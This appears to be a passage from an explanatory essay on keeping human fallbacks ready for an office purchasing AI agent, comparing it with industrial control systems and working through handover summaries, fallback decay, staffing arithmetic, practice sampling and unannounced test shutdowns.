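Google's cooling controller can hand over to on-site rules, and DEPLOY-RL leaves a conventional controller in charge when it abstains. At Yokkaichi, returning to normal operation meant people setting the valves by hand. A person is often the only fallback for a general AI agent too, at least for work that needs judgement.

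The person who takes over from the agent needs a short account of the situation. Bhatia and Neuman recommend a summary of what the agent has completed, what the system has undone, what is still pending and what nobody can reverse. An audit log contains most of this, but an employee with a deadline in two hours can't read thousands of lines to find it.

Handing work back to the agent needs the same care. If the employee places the order and the department then restarts the agent with its old memory, the agent may place the order again. A standby controller avoids the equivalent problem by sending its output back to the main controller. With an agent, the employee has to record what happened before the restart, and the agent has to check the supplier's records before it continues.

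Fallbacks also become less reliable while nobody is using them. John Rezabek explains in Control Global that the engineers who first set up such systems knew about their less obvious settings. As they retire, network specialists often take over support and may not know these settings exist. Even replacing an instrument can change the fallback. Older devices reported a temperature above the configured range as a normal reading, but newer ones may mark it as uncertain, and by default the controller then switches to manual. An engineer who replaces a 1999 device therefore has to know which setting to check.

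An office fallback can decay in similar ways, and the decay isn't visible while the agent is running well. Employees move to other jobs, passwords for supplier websites expire, and the company cancels its licence for the old ordering software. If the fallback is an older model version, it may stop working when a tool changes, or the model's provider may withdraw it.

Loss of practice also reduces how much the agent can safely do. If the employee now needs 40 minutes per order instead of 20, the limit on waiting deposits falls from 24 to 12. If nobody recalculates the limit, the agent will keep working to the old one, which the fallback can no longer support.

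Suppose the agent handles 2,000 purchases a month. At 20 minutes each, employees would need about 667 hours to do this work, or roughly four full-time jobs. Keeping four people on standby would be expensive and would remove most of the reason for using the agent. One full-time employee could handle about 480 purchases a month, or 24% of the total, so after a stop the department would have to decide which ones come first, with purchases that involve deposits near the top.

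Practice takes much less work. If employees handle a random 5% of purchases themselves, they will process 100 a month, which takes about 33 hours. Theகsample should mix routine and difficult orders, because employees who see only the difficult ones that the agent passes on will lose their familiarity with the routine ones, which make up most of the backlog after a stop. A random sample also lets the department keep comparing its employees with the agent, much as the alternating days did in the cooling trial.

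The department should also switch the agent off occasionally, without warning, at a time when a failure would do little harm. It can then count how many half-finished purchases employees complete before the deadline and use that number to set the agent's limit for the next month.
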